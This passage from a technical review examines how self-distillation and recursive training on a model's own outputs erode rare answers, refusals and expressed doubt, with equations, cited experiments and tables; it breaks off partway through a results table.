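Lukasik and colleagues therefore propose giving each class its own mixture of teacher predictions and true labels, with the teacher's weight falling to zero for classes where the teacher is wrong on average. On the thinned CIFAR-100, this raised average accuracy to 48.6% and accuracy on the ten worst classes to 4.2%, better than without distillation. On ImageNet, in a setup where plain distillation had lowered accuracy on the ten worst classes from 23.6% to 22.0%, it recovered most of the loss. It did not improve accuracy on the 100 worst classes of a thinned ImageNet. The method also needs true labels,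 both for the mixture and for measuring where the teacher fails.

Later work confirms that distillation affects classes unequally, but does not show that it singles out rare ones. Mohammadshahi and Ioannou (2024), in *What's Left After Distillation?*, mostly distilled large networks into smaller ones. They found significant changes in relative accuracy for up to 41% of classes, even on balanced data. However, they tested each class at the 5% level, so chance alone would flag about five of CIFAR-100's 100 classes. When they compared distilled and undistilled students at moderate temperatures (higher temperatures soften the teacher's predictions), they flagged between four and nine. The changes on ImageNet are too numerous to be chance, but they include gains as well as losses. Raising the temperature, short of extreme values, also made the students' predictions fairer across demographic groups.

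### Recursive labels that discard relevant variables

The reversal in the two-group example has a close counterpart in newer work on variable screening. When a dataset has thousands of variables, statisticians often keep only those that correlate most strongly with the labels and fit a model to them. In *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, Zhang and Chen (2026) study what happens when the labels come from the latest in a long series of models, each trained on labels from the one before.

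They track the margin, which is the gap between the weakest relevant variable and the strongest irrelevant variable that could displace it. If the variables are uncorrelated, each generation multiplies the average margin by $r/p$, where $r$ is the number of training examples and $p$ is the number of variables, which is larger. The margin shrinks but never turns negative, like the refusal score without overlap. If the variables are correlated, some relevant ones fade faster than others and part of their signal leaks into irrelevant ones, so the margin can turn negative.

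Screening can also fail when the variables are uncorrelated. Correlations estimated from a finite sample have some error, and once that error exceeds the margin, screening starts to drop relevant variables. If the model adds no noise to its labels, the selection eventually becomes random. Sampling error poses the same risk to a refusal score of −0.03.

Zhang and Chen also tested the loop on a dataset with 71 observations of 4,088 gene-expression variables. Under three screening methods, the selected variables drifted from those that would have been selected using real labels, and predictions got worse even when the final model was trained on real labels. No later fit can use a variable that screening has dropped. Keeping real labels for half of the observations reduced the damage. But more data cannot help if correlation has already reversed the ranking.

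### What carries over to language models

The two-group example uses squared error, but language models train with cross-entropy, which scores the probability given to each token. Overlap plays much the same role in theoretical results for cross-entropy. Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, find that self-distillation in effect averages labels among examples with highly correlated features. With enough rounds, this can correct every wrong label in a noisy dataset. The same averaging would replace a refusal with an answer when the refused prompt is surrounded by similar prompts that the model answers.

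Nagarajan, Menon and colleagues (2023), in *On student-teacher deviations in distillation*, prove a version of the shrinkage result for gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure used to train real networks. Training for a time $t$ fits a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda t}$ of a component with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and a student of a briefly trained teacher fits the product of two such fractions. This favours strong components, and the authors saw the same bias in small networks trained with cross-entropy. They also compared the confidence of students and teachers in more than 20 settings. In image tasks, students were typically less confident than the teacher where the teacher was unsure, but in most text-classification tasks, they were more confident than the teacher where the teacher was confident. Under the theorem, every score shrinks towards zero, so it does not predict this second pattern.

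A larger obstacle is that every student in the theorem is fitted from scratch, with a penalty that pulls its function towards zero. *Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) shows that no explicit penalty is needed. In its linear model, each student starts from zero and trains on fresh inputs. If there are fewer examples than parameters, the student loses weak directions first. With at least as many examples as parameters, it copies the teacher exactly and loses nothing.

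A language model starts from existing weights, which changes the calculation. Suppose the penalty measures distance from a starting function $\mathbf{f}_{\text{start}}$ instead of from zero. One round then gives

$$\mathbf{f}_{t+1}-\mathbf{f}_{\text{start}} = \mathbf{G}\,(c\,\mathbf{I}+\mathbf{G})^{-1}\,(\mathbf{f}_t-\mathbf{f}_{\text{start}})$$

If the student starts from the teacher's weights, $\mathbf{f}_{\text{start}}$ equals $\mathbf{f}_t$, so the right-hand side is zero and nothing shrinks. (If the student trains on sampled text instead of soft predictions, the update is zero only on average.) If the student instead restarts from the original model each round, the first round also changes nothing, because the targets are that model's own predictions. Shrinkage can then reduce only later changes from another source, such as extra text given to the teacher. It pulls the student back towards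 the original model, including its refusals.

The difference is clearest when the training prompts include no harmful ones. In the example with similarity 0.5, a model fitted from scratch to ordinary prompts alone immediately gives harmful prompts a score of +0.48, because it has learned only to answer and generalizes from that. A student that starts from the teacher's weights and trains on the same prompts already matches its targets, so it keeps its refusals.

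Weight decay restores some pull towards zero even when weights carry over, but this pull can be much weaker in fine-tuning than in Gao and colleagues' experiments. They removed between 0.3% and 2.1% of the weights' size per step, over 600 steps. Fine-tuning with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay coefficient of 0.1 removes a millionth per step, or 0.1% over 1,000 steps. Their linear formula was also quantitatively inaccurate for the small nonlinear network. The exposure an association needed to survive grew with about the third power of the decay rate, not roughly in proportion to it as the formula predicts. Gao and colleagues leave tests of the eigenvalue version, and tests on real language data, to future work.

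## How training on a model's own samples loses rare answers

A student that starts from its teacher's weights already makes the same soft predictions, so it learns nothing from them. Training on sampled text can still change the student, because the proportions in a finite batch of answers rarely match the teacher's probabilities exactly, and the student learns the proportions in the batch. Rare answers can disappear this way even if no component shrinks.

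### How chance removes an answer

Suppose a model gives a particular answer to a prompt 2% of the time, and the student trains on 100 independent samples of the model's answers to that prompt. The probability that none of them contains the answer is $0.98^{100}$, or about 13%. In general, if the model gives an answer with probability $p$, the chance that it is missing from all $M$ samples is $(1-p)^M$. For an answer the model gives half the time, the chance that it is missing from all 100 samples is less than one in $10^{30}$.

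Now let the student copy the proportions in its data exactly, and let its own samples become the next training set. Riis (2026), in *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems*, identifies this loop with Wright–Fisher drift, a model from population genetics in which gene variants spread or die out by chance. If $\mu_t$ is the answer's share after round $t$, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t]=\mu_t, \qquad \mathrm{Var}(\mu_{t+1}\mid\mu_t)=\frac{\mu_t(1-\mu_t)}{M}$$

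The first equation implies that the expected share stays at 2% in every round, but in any single run the share changes randomly from round to round. Its standard deviation in the first round is 1.4 percentage points, which is 70% of the share itself. For an answer with a share of 50%, the standard deviation is 5 points, or 10% of the share.

An answer's share changes randomly from round to round until it reaches zero or 100%. At zero, the student has no example of the answer, so it cannot return, and at 100% there is no other answer to sample. The average share across runs does not change, so an answer that starts at 2% must end at 100% in 2% of runs and at zero in the other 98%. Likewise, an answer that starts at 60% ends at zero in 40% of runs. Rare answers are lost more often only because they start closer to zero.

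How long this takes depends on the sample size. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024), in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, bound the probability that the answer has gone by round $k$:

$$\Pr(\mu_k=0)\le e^{-Mp\,g_k}, \qquad g_1=1, \quad g_{k+1}=1-e^{-g_k}$$

For an answer with a 2% share and 100 samples, the bound on the chance of losing the answer is 14% after one round, 28% after two (which matches the exact figure), 54% after five and 71% after ten. With 10,000 samples, the bound is far below one in a trillion after ten rounds and does not reach 50% until about round 570. The number of rounds it takes to lose an answer grows roughly in proportion to the number of times the answer occurs in the original data.

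$M$ is harder to define for a language model, because self-distillation often draws only one answer per prompt. A network shares its weights across prompts, so training on "I don't know" for one question also makes that reply more likely on similar questions. If a model gives this reply with probability 2% on each of 3,000 questions, about 60 of the sampled answers will contain it. If it does so only on one kind of question, and the set has 50 of those, the expected number is one, and there is a 36% chance that no sampled answer contains it.

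Unlike the simple loop, language models never give a token a probability of exactly zero, so an answer missing from the samples becomes less likely but not impossible. Restarting every round from the original model also restores some of that answer's probability.

A model trained on its own samples loses phrases more easily than the words in them. Riis demonstrates this with a model that predicts each word from the two before it. Riis fitted the model to Arthur Conan Doyle's fiction, then refitted it to its own output for ten generations. Rare word sequences disappeared, and the model fell back on shorter contexts, which made its text more generic. In such a loop, "cannot", "be" and "certain" might all stay common while "cannot be certain" disappears.

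A rare answer's expected share stays constant only if nothing filters the samples. A filter adds selection to drift, and the result then depends on which samples it keeps. For instance, a filter that keeps only correct solutions would discard every "I don't know", however common that reply was.

### Model collapse and its corrections

In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) brought this kind of loss to wide attention as "model collapse". In early collapse, a model loses the low-probability events in the tails of the original distribution. In late collapse, the distribution it has learned bears little resemblance to the original and often has much less variety. For a choice among separate answers, they make the same argument as above, that each run ends with a single answer and that a given answer's chance of surviving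 equals its starting share. They also prove that a bell curve repeatedly refitted to its own samples narrows to zero width, while its expected distance from the original grows without limit.

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2025) made a minor correction to the paper in *Author Correction*, replacing one wrong symbol in the statement of which generation's data the mathematical models use. Later researchers have disputed the paper's interpretation more than its mathematics. Suresh and colleagues derive rates that imply forgetting is slow when samples are large. Ott (2025) proves in *Context Collapse* that, for bell curves and linear regression, collapse happens in almost every individual run, not just on average, unless the data grow fast enough or earlier data stay in the training set.

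Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions of model collapse, some of which conflict. They point out that the refitted bell curve moves away from the original because its centre wanders, not because its tails vanish, although the tails do vanish. They also object that many papers assume developers delete all old data after each generation, which is unrealistic for models trained on the web. That objection is weaker for self-distillation, where each round often trains only on the newest outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues still regard the threat to the tails as real.

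The language-model experiment by Shumailov and colleagues is weak evidence about chance loss in particular, because two features of its setup favour likely text whatever the sample size. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own continuations. They generated these with beam search, which tracks several candidate continuations and looks for a likely one, whereas sampling draws continuations in proportion to their probability. They also trained for five or ten epochs (full passes over the data) per generation.

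Later generations produced more text that the first model considered likely, but also a longer tail of text that it would never have produced. In an earlier version of the experiment that Schaeffer and colleagues examined, perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts real text, rose at first and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above its starting value. They argue that these results count as collapse if the term means the appearance of invented data, but not if it means error that grows without limit, the loss or blurring of distinct groups in the data, or the loss of the tails.

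### Why exact sampling has no preferred direction

Chance alone moves shares up as often as it needs to in order to balance the falls. The same balance holds for gradient training, as Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026), in *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, point out. Training on a sampled answer $y$ moves the weights $\theta$ in the direction that makes $y$ more likely. If $y$ comes from the model's own distribution $p_\theta$, the average of these moves is

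$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(y)\big]=\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\frac{\nabla_\theta p_\theta(y)}{p_\theta(y)}=\nabla_\theta\sum_y p_\theta(y)=0$$

The last step holds because the probabilities always add up to one, whatever the weights.

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability 4% and answers it with probability 96%. A single score controls the choice, and a higher score makes refusal more likely. Training on a refusal raises the score in proportion to 0.96, because the model gave refusal a low probability. Training on an answer lowers it in proportion to 0.04. In a typical batch of 100 samples, four refusals raise the score by 3.84 units in total and 96 answers lower it by the same amount, so the changes cancel.

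The result covers only the average update at the current weights. A particular batch may contain two refusals or seven, and this variation causes the drift described above. But exact sampling does not systematically make refusals less likely, so if a model's outputs sharpen steadily from round to round, some step in the loop must depart from it.

### Repeated passes and discarded tokens

In practice, models are often trained on each sampled answer more than once. By the second pass, the model has already become more likely to give that answer, so it is no longer a fair sample of the model's current output. Suppose a model refuses each of 100 prompts with probability 4%, and the training set contains one sampled response to each prompt. If the student fits these responses perfectly, and training on one prompt doesn't affect the others, it will always refuse about four of the prompts and never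 refuse the rest. The average refusal rate is still about 4%, but on every prompt the student has lost either the ability to refuse or the ability to answer.

Truncation is the other departure from exact sampling. Top-p sampling ranks the possible next tokens by probability, keeps the smallest group at the top whose probabilities add up to at least $p$ (typically 0.95), and discards the rest. Suppose a response begins with "Here" in 96% of cases and with the opening word of a refusal in 4%. "Here" alone passes the threshold, so the sampler picks it every time and never produces a refusal, whereas a thousand exact samples would include about 40. Training on the top-p samples therefore only pushes the probability of a refusal down, while under exact sampling the upward and downward updates cancelled out.

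Whether the sampler keeps a refusal depends on the probabilities of the other openings as well as the refusal's. If "Here" had a probability of 94%, the refusal 4% and other openings 2%, the sampler would keep both "Here" and the refusal. Refusals would then make up 4.1% of the samples, slightly more than under exact sampling.

Truncation also makes a rare answer much more likely to be lost by chance. Suppose the refusal starts at 6% and "Here" at 94%, so that top-p sampling keeps both. After one round of training on 100 samples, if the model matches their frequencies exactly, the refusal has a 0.2% chance of falling to zero. It has a 44% chance of falling to 5% or less, and top-p sampling will then never pick it again.

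On a prompt that the model refuses 96% of the time, the same cut removes the compliant answers instead. Truncation therefore strengthens refusal on prompts that a model already refuses reliably, but can weaken it on borderline prompts, where refusal is the minority response. This effect does not depend on how often people send such prompts. Developers often truncate on purpose, as Zhang, Bai and colleagues did in the programming study, because many improbable tokens are mistakes. But a cut based on probability also removes rare refusals.

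### Five rounds with a small language model

Sumit and colleagues measured both effects in Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model, with its reasoning mode turned off. In each round, the model answered the same 3,000 trivia and search-engine questions once each, with top-p set to 0.95. They then trained it on its answers for two epochs, starting each round from the previous round's weights. After five rounds, they compared the model with the original on 600 multiple-choice questions, using three random seeds. They measured the model's confidence by the probabilities it assigned to the option letters.

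Accuracy barely changed, from 0.573 to 0.567, but the entropy of the model's own answers fell by 60% between the first set and the fifth, from 0.293 to 0.117 nats per token. In a choice between two tokens, the same fall in entropy would mean that the less likely token's probability dropped from about 8.6% to 2.5%. Real tokens vary widely around these averages, so the comparison gives only a rough idea of how much probability the alternatives lost.

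The model also became less accurate on the fifth of questions where it was most confident. Its accuracy on these fell from 0.867 to 0.800, or about eight more mistakes in 120 questions. In proportional terms, accuracy above the 25% expected from guessing fell by 11% on these questions, against 2% overall. The study's original hypothesis was that calibration would degrade in an earlier round than accuracy. One seed supported this, and the other two were inconclusive because the raw change in calibration was too small. The model's average confidence started at 0.963, so it had little room to rise.

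To find what caused the sharpening, the researchers removed the two departures from exact sampling one at a time and then together. The table gives the fraction of entropy the model kept per round and the resulting fraction after four rounds.

| Training loop | Entropy kept per round | Left after four rounds | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two epochs, top-p 0.95 (standard) | 0.795 | 40% | 3 |
| Two epochs, exact sampling | 0.856 | 54% | 1 |
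| Two epochs on half the answers, top-p 0.95 | 0.881 | 60% | 3 |
| One epoch, top-p 0.95 | 0.944 | 79% | 3 |
| One epoch, exact sampling | 1.003 | 101% | 1 |

One epoch takes half as many training steps as two, which might by itself explain the improvement. But training for two epochs on half the answers takes the same number of steps as one epoch on all of them, and it kept less entropy, so repetition does harm beyond the extra training. Sumit and colleagues conclude that repetition caused most of the sharpening and that truncation caused the rest. With both removed, entropy stayed flat, as expected if the average update is zero, although this crucial run used only one seed.

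Truncation also reinforced itself. At the start, the most likely token had a probability of at least 0.95 at 73% of steps, so it was the only token that could be sampled there. After five rounds, this share had risen to 90%. A sharper model leaves fewer tokens to sample from, and training on the resulting text sharpens the model further.

These measurements support the mechanism but do not show that any safety behaviour disappeared. Falling entropy means that unlikely outputs as a group lose probability, but a rare refusal or "I don't know" may not be among those that lose the most. The probabilities a model assigns to option letters also do not show whether it would express doubt in words.

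### What the remedies preserve

Several changes to the loop reduced the damage, but they affected the overall level of confidence differently from its discrimination, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. To measure changes in the level, Sumit and colleagues first divided the original model's scores by a constant, called a temperature, so that its average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. They applied the same constant after five rounds. In the table below, positive drift means the model had become overconfident, and negative drift means it had become underconfident.

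| Training loop | Drift in confidence | Discrimination | Accuracy of the most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 0.711 | 0.867 |
| Standard loop | +0.049 | 0.704 | 0.800 |
| One epoch | −0.017 | 0.727 | 0.844 |
| Truncated cross-entropy | −0.019 | 0.714 | 0.831 |
| Entropy bonus | 0.000 | 0.715 | 0.831 |
| Focal loss | −0.132 | 0.742 | 0.908 |
| Two exact samples per prompt | −0.069 | 0.742 | 0.883 |

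Truncated cross-entropy skips tokens the model already gives a probability above 0.9, and an entropy bonus rewards the model for spreading its probability more widely. These two methods and training for a single epoch kept confidence about right but did not significantly improve discrimination. Focal loss, which gives less weight to tokens the model already predicts confidently, and using two samples per prompt both improved discrimination but made the model underconfident. Replacing half of the model's answers with reference answers also made it underconfident.

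A filter based on confidence had the opposite effect. Keeping only the half of the answers in which the model was most confident produced a drift of +0.046, compared with −0.003 for a random half. This test used one seed, but the direction makes sense because the filter selects the lowest-entropy answers. Some developers use such filters to keep bad text out of the training data, which could also remove tentative answers.

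Setting a new temperature after each round corrects most errors in the model's confidence. Sumit and colleagues chose the temperature that made the model's average entropy on the test questions match that of the calibrated original, without using the labels. This worked nearly as well as fitting the temperature to correct answers, both in the small model and in checks on an 8-billion-parameter version. With focal loss, it reduced the average calibration error from 0.147 to 0.094 and kept the gain in discrimination. They applied the correction to option letters, so the result does not show that sampling at a higher temperature would bring back a lost refusal.

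Even in the run where entropy stayed flat, confidence drifted by −0.073 on the multiple-choice questions, so stable entropy on one task does not guarantee stable confidence on another. The comparison of remedies found modest differences and used only one small model, with at most three seeds per method and no correction for the number of comparisons. The researchers could not establish whether focal loss improved discrimination more than training less would have.

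### A category that outlasts its typical members

A behaviour can keep its share of a model's output while its character changes. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (Zhang, Du and Luhan, 2026) reports a clear case in image generation. The researchers trained models on small pictures from Fashion-MNIST, 80% of them T-shirts or tops and 20% bags. A separate classifier counted the generated bags and identified the typical ones. A bag was typical if the classifier scored it at least as high as the median real bag.

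Each of six rounds used 128 pictures. In the main comparison, 72 were fresh real pictures and 56 came from the previous model. In one version, the researchers added random noise to the internal codes from which the model produced those 56. Bags still made up more than 20% of the output after every round, but typical bags fell to 57.4% of their original share, compared with 81.9% without the noise.

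The noise moved pictures in every direction. Because there were far more tops than bags, more pictures crossed into the bag category than out of it. This increased the number of bags, with a net gain of 2.3 percentage points per round among the pictures fed back. The same noise moved typical bags towards the edge of their category, and their share of the pictures fed back fell by 3.7 points.

Most of this loss occurred because the noise pushed in the same direction in every round. But even without noise, typical bags ended below half of their original share in 42% of runs when each round included only eight real pictures.

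The sampling method also mattered. Zhang and colleagues compared ten generators on two-dimensional data, including one with a deterministic sampler that accumulated outliers. By the sixth round, outliers made up 47% of that generator's samples on the rare side, compared with 12.5% when it used a truncated version of the sampler. Truncation therefore protected typical members of the rare side in this test, although in text it can remove a minority answer altogether.

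Bags at 20% are not very rare, and ordinary language-model training does not add this kind of noise, so the size of the effect does not carry over. The measurement problem may carry over, because a model could still refuse 4% of requests after its firm, clear refusals had given way to vague or partial ones, and a count of refusals would not show the change.

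## Loss of expressed doubt during reasoning

Models that reason in writing often interrupt themselves with "wait" or "maybe" when a problem is hard. A teacher with a worked solution in its prompt writes far fewer of these words, and the student learns the same confident style but has no solution to rely on. This training pushes the student consistently towards using fewer such words, so it can reduce common words as well as rare ones.

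### How a solution in the prompt removes doubt

Kim and colleagues measured the effect on 100 mathematics problems that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small reasoning model, had solved in one to four of eight attempts. The model then answered them with different amounts of help in the prompt. Some prompts included a full solution, with the reasoning behind a correct answer and a final write-up. Others included only the write-up, which was about 640 tokens long, or a response that the model had written earlier with the full solution available.

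| Extra text in the prompt | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response | Doubt words per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 | 14.0 |
| Write-up only | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 | 13.3 |
| Earlier response written with the solution | 95% | 2,808 | 24.1 | 8.6 |
| Full solution | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 | 4.7 |

The last column divides the word counts by the response lengths. With the full solution, doubt words fell by 95% per response and by two thirds per 1,000 tokens, so shorter responses explain much of the decline but not all of it. The write-up alone raised accuracy from 30% to 78% but left most of the doubt in place. The large drop came only when the prompt contained a line of reasoning that the model could follow, so access to the answer does not remove doubt by itself.

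Kim and colleagues describe the amount of help as the information that the extra text $c$ gives about an ideal response $y^*$ to the prompt $x$:

$$I(y^*;c\mid x)=H(y^*\mid x)-H(y^*\mid x,c)$$

Here $H$ is entropy, so the formula gives the reduction in uncertainty once $c$ is available. The full solution must be at least as informative as its write-up or a response derived from it. The theory does not determine which of those two is more informative, but expressed doubt fell in the order the authors assumed.

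Instructing the model to include as much uncertainty as possible did not undo the effect. With the full solution still in the prompt, doubt words rose only from 8.8 to 31.4 per response.

### How the student learns the confident style

*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review of on-policy self-distillation, distinguishes two kinds of contribution from extra text: an understanding of the problem, which can transfer to the student, and shortcuts tied to the reference answer, which cannot. A confident tone that depends on having the answer is closer to a shortcut, but the loss function rewards the student for matching both kinds of contribution.

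Kim and colleagues first tested this off-policy, with ordinary fine-tuning on text the model had written. They built two training sets of 800 correct responses. The model wrote one set without help, using about 12,000 tokens per response, and the other with access to full solutions, using about 2,000. The table gives accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks, the hardest being the two AIME competitions.

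| Training responses | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.79 | 37.92 | 89.06 | 92.19 |
| Written without help | 51.04 | 40.00 | 87.66 | 90.93 |
| Written with the full solution | 20.21 | 12.71 | 57.03 | 65.52 |

Every response in both sets was correct, yet the model lost more than half of its accuracy on both AIME competitions after training on the guided set. Training the model on its own unguided responses did little harm, so the damage came from the solutions in the teacher's prompt, not from self-training itself. The comparison does not isolate the effect of losing expressed doubt, because guided responses were also six times shorter and may have skipped steps that the student needed.

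*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) shows how on-policy training discourages doubt, even though the student writes the text. A larger model, the teacher, scored each word of a small student's responses, once with the answer in its prompt and once without. In a response that reached the right answer, the teacher with the answer gave "Maybe" about a fifth of the probability the student had given it. In a response that went wrong, it gave the "wait" in "But wait" less than a hundredth of the student's probability. Training on the scores given with the answer makes both words less likely, even where rechecking might have caught a mistake. Without the answer, the same teacher tended to support such words.

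Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when one model was both student and teacher. The gap between the two was larger than average on every form of the doubt words they measured, from 1.9 times the average for "Wait" to 6.8 times for "Hmm".

Their on-policy experiments used the method from *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues, 2026). The teacher was a frozen copy of the starting model, and training used about 14,000 mathematics problems. Accuracy on AIME 2024 fell by 40.7% for the DeepSeek model, 45.9% for Qwen3-1.7B and 12.1% for Qwen3-8B. Reinforcement learning on the same problems, which rewards the model only for correct final answers, raised the DeepSeek model's accuracy from 54.7 to 56.0. When the teacher received only the write-up, self-distillation did less damage, but the DeepSeek model still ended below its starting accuracy.

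One problem in that competition is to count the ways to fill a grid of two rows and three columns with digits. The two rows, read as three-digit numbers, must add up to 999, and the three columns, read as two-digit numbers, must add up to 99. The self-distilled model worked out that the digits in each column add up to 9, counted 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 grids and stopped. It had dropped the requirement on the column numbers, which forces the top row's digits to add up to 8. The model trained with reinforcement learning checked its work several times and found the correct answer, 45. Kim and colleagues chose this example, so it illustrates the failure but does not show how often it happens.

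### Whether the missing doubt causes the errors

Shorter reasoning and fewer doubt words occur together, so either could explain the lower accuracy. Kim and colleagues tried to separate them by suppressing doubt words during reinforcement learning. Their reinforcement learning method normally gives every word in a response the same weight, positive if the response did better than average and negative if it did worse. They instead set the weight of each doubt word to −0.5 or lower, even in correct responses. The model's responses became shorter and less accurate, as they had under self-distillation, but accuracy fell less.

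This experiment is the best evidence that losing doubt does harm, but it had no control run penalising ten equally common words unrelated to doubt. Some of the damage could therefore come from penalising any ten words that the model uses often.

A companion paper, *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), gives a reason why written doubt should help. It argues that, because a language model chooses each word based on the text so far, an internal signal that something is wrong cannot guide later steps until it appears in that text. This is somewhat too strong, because later steps can also use the network's internal activations for earlier words. But once the model has written "wait, is that correct?", a check is a natural continuation.

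The researchers tested the idea on failed responses from two models that rarely correct themselves. They cut each response off between 20% and 90% of the way through, inserted a short expression of doubt that did not identify the error, and let the model continue. About 15% of the failed responses then reached the right answer. When the model generated a new continuation without the inserted doubt, some responses cut early also reached the right answer, but almost none of those cut at 90% did.

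Across four reasoning models, only 24% of the corrections that began without a visible error occurred in reasoning that had gone wrong. In the companion paper, Kim and colleagues argue that such spontaneous doubt is still useful, because many errors produce no contradiction that would prompt a check. They also found that 800 training examples are enough to teach a model this habit or to suppress it, so it can disappear within a single round of self-distillation.

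### Models that reason at length

Kaur and colleagues trained five "thinking" models, which write long chains of reasoning before they answer, on 15,000 mathematics problems each. Each model's teacher was a frozen copy of itself with a full solution in its prompt. Average accuracy on three competitions fell for all five models, from 37.2% to 30.8% in the worst case and from 61.2% to 60.4% in the mildest. Accuracy fell in all three training runs of each model, although the mildest loss was within the margin of error.

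With a limit of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens per response, the trained models did as well as the originals or better, because their shorter reasoning fitted within the limit. With a limit of 32,000 tokens or more, most did worse. Another experiment suggests that this was due to the teacher's access to solutions rather than the 4,096-token cap on responses during training. Under the same cap, a small student improved from 37.2% to 39.2% when its larger teacher did not have the solutions, but fell to 35.0% when the teacher had them. Giving the teacher only the final answer also did less harm than giving it the full solution.

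Having the full solution changed the teacher's predictions most where the reasoning could branch. Kaur and colleagues call a position a fork if the most likely next token has a probability below 25%. For one thinking model, the median share of positions in a response that were forks fell from about 8.3% to 3.5% when the teacher had the solution. For a related model without long reasoning, the share stayed near 6%. This may be why self-distillation helped models without long reasoning more reliably.

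The researchers compared 7,200 pairs of responses from before and after training to see what the students had learned. They counted three kinds of words: checking ("verify", "make sure"), backtracking ("wait", "another way") and hedging ("maybe", "probably").

| Family | Per response, before → after | Loss | Per 1,000 tokens, before → after | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checking | 26.1 → 17.3 | 34% | 1.63 → 1.35 | 17% |
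| Backtracking | 124.2 → 100.6 | 19% | 6.45 → 6.29 | 2% |
| Hedging | 72.2 → 55.2 | 24% | 3.79 → 3.62 | 4% |

Whether expressed doubt fell more than accuracy depends on whether doubt is counted per response or per 1,000 tokens. Averaged over the five models, accuracy fell by about 8% of its starting value. Every family of doubt expressions fell by more than that per response, but backtracking and hedging fell by less per 1,000 tokens. The models mostly stopped reasoning sooner, and they expressed doubt slightly less often in what they did write. Kaur and colleagues do not claim that the loss of these words caused the drop in accuracy.

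### Fixed and moving teachers

A moving teacher can become more confident as the student does, which gives the student a more confident target at the next step. Kim and colleagues compared moving and frozen teachers on the DeepSeek model. Their moving teacher shifted 5% of the way towards the student after each step, so after 100 steps less than 1% of its weights came from the original model. With the moving teacher, responses shortened more sharply than with the frozen one, and accuracy fell further.

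The authors interpret this as a feedback loop. The comparison is the most direct evidence that the loss compounds, but it is limited because they report it as curves for a single model, and the curves show response length and accuracy, not doubt words.

A frozen teacher can reverse part of the change. When Kim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, responses first became about 900 tokens shorter and then lengthened slightly. They attribute the lengthening to the shorter solutions, which gave the teacher less information and made its predictions more hesitant again. In their experiments, a smaller learning rate delayed the damage, but the model still ended up reasoning in the same way, as one would expect if the teacher's style determines the result of training.

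A moving teacher can do better than a frozen one. *When Should the Teacher Move?* (2026) compares several schedules over 300 steps of training on chemistry questions. Training collapsed at step 189 when the teacher copied the student every 50 steps. A teacher frozen at the start reached a score of 0.725, and one updated by a slow moving average reached 0.713. The best result, 0.806, came from a rule that updated the teacher three times, after checks on the student's reward and response length. With the moving average, entropy rose during training, so this loop did not simply make the model more confident.

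*Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (2026) reports that, for models that answer questions by searching, a moving-average teacher gave better final results than a frozen one. A moving teacher amplifies whatever the student is learning, which can be a useful skill. The argument that loss of doubt compounds therefore depends on mathematics problems with full solutions, where the initial push is already harmful.

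Some failures are too severe to count as a loss of doubt. In *Rebellious Student* (2026), the score of Qwen3-8B-Base, a model without instruction training, fell to zero within 20 steps of self-distillation on mathematics. The paper links such instability to the suppression of words like "wait", but the model's responses also grew much longer, which looks more like degeneration than a shift to short, confident reasoning.

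### When likely solutions become likelier

Self-distillation can also narrow the range of solutions that a model tries, and here a solution's initial probability does matter. Nicolicioiu and colleagues study loops in which the teacher's extra text is a correct response, usually one that the student itself has just written. For a given prompt, let $p(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the original model, and $p(y\mid c)$ its probability when a correct response $c$ is also in the prompt. They prove that the best possible student gives $y$ a probability $q(y)$ with

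$$\log q(y)=\frac{\beta\,\log p(y)+\mathbb{E}_c\log p(y\mid c)}{1+\beta}+\text{constant}$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_c$ is an average over randomly chosen correct responses, and the constant makes the probabilities add up to one. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of a penalty for moving away from the original model.

Suppose a model solves a problem by algebra 80% of the time and by geometry 20% of the time, always correctly. An algebraic example in its prompt raises its use of algebra to 95%, and a geometric example lowers it to 20%. The examples come from the model's own responses, so 80% of them are algebraic, and the teacher's average use of algebra is still 80%. But with $\beta=0$, the formula gives a student that uses algebra 89% of the time, which doubles the ratio of algebra to geometry from 4 to 8. An ideal reinforcement learner would leave the ratio at 4, because both methods earn the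 same reward.

The increase comes from placing the student first in the KL term, which makes the best student a geometric average of the teacher's distributions. This average lowers the probability of geometry because the teacher gives it only 5% whenever the example is algebraic. With the teacher first, the best student would match the ordinary average and stay at 80%.

The same formula can describe doubt, but the result differs. Suppose 90% of a model's responses contain some hesitation, and any worked solution in the prompt reduces this to 10%. With $\beta=0$, the best student hesitates in 10% of its responses. The starting rate is then absent from the formula, so the result would be the same if hesitation had begun at 30%.

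Nicolicioiu and colleagues compared self-distillation with reinforcement learning on two models, using science questions. They measured the average accuracy of a single response and the chance that at least one of 16 responses was correct.

| Model and training | One response | At least one of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, reinforcement learning | 71.9% | 83.6% |
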